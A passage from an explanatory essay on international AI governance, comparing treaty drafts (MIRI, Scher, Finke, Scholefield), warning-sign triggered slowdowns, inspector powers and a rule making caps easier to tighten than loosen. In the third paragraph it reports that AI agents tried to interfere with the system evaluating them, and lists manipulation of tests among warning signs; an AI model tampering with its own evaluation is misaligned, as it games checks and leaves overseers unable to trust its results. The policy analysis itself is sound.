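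They reply that a lead is worthless if nobody can control the technology at the end of the race. This argument may convince leaders who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but it will not convince those who think the risk is negligible.

Wagman suggests a narrower bargain, in which the governments agree on warning signs and slow specified kinds of development if those signs appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. Each country could keep its lead until the signs appear, which makes the agreement easier to sign.

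Some of the signs that would trigger a slowdown may already have appeared. Wagman notes that OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them during the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. If so, the governments would have to slow down at once or choose a higher trigger, and whichever government was ahead would prefer the higher one. They would also need evidence from inside companies, and Anthropic recently redacted much of the internal evidence that METR had found most informative.

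### Who would decide

Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for an American company's training run in Texas, and an American inspector would have the same power in China. An official no American elected could ban a line of research overnight. The research rules might also violate the right to free speech in the United States. The draft's closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

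Scher and colleagues limit the Director-General's power with the 30-day expiry, the two vetoes and the Executive Council's power to recall the official. Finke's organisation could only propose conditions, while Scholefield and colleagues would give the decisions to national institutes. These safeguards make an agreement easier for governments to accept, but they also make it easier for one government to block or delay a stricter limit.

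Governments could reduce this conflict by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. They could let an international official tighten a cap for a month, within a range that legislatures had already approved, but require both governments' consent for any loosening. Loosening needs the stronger check because a company could train a dangerous model before anyone corrected a mistake, whereas a mistaken restriction would delay companies' work by a few weeks.
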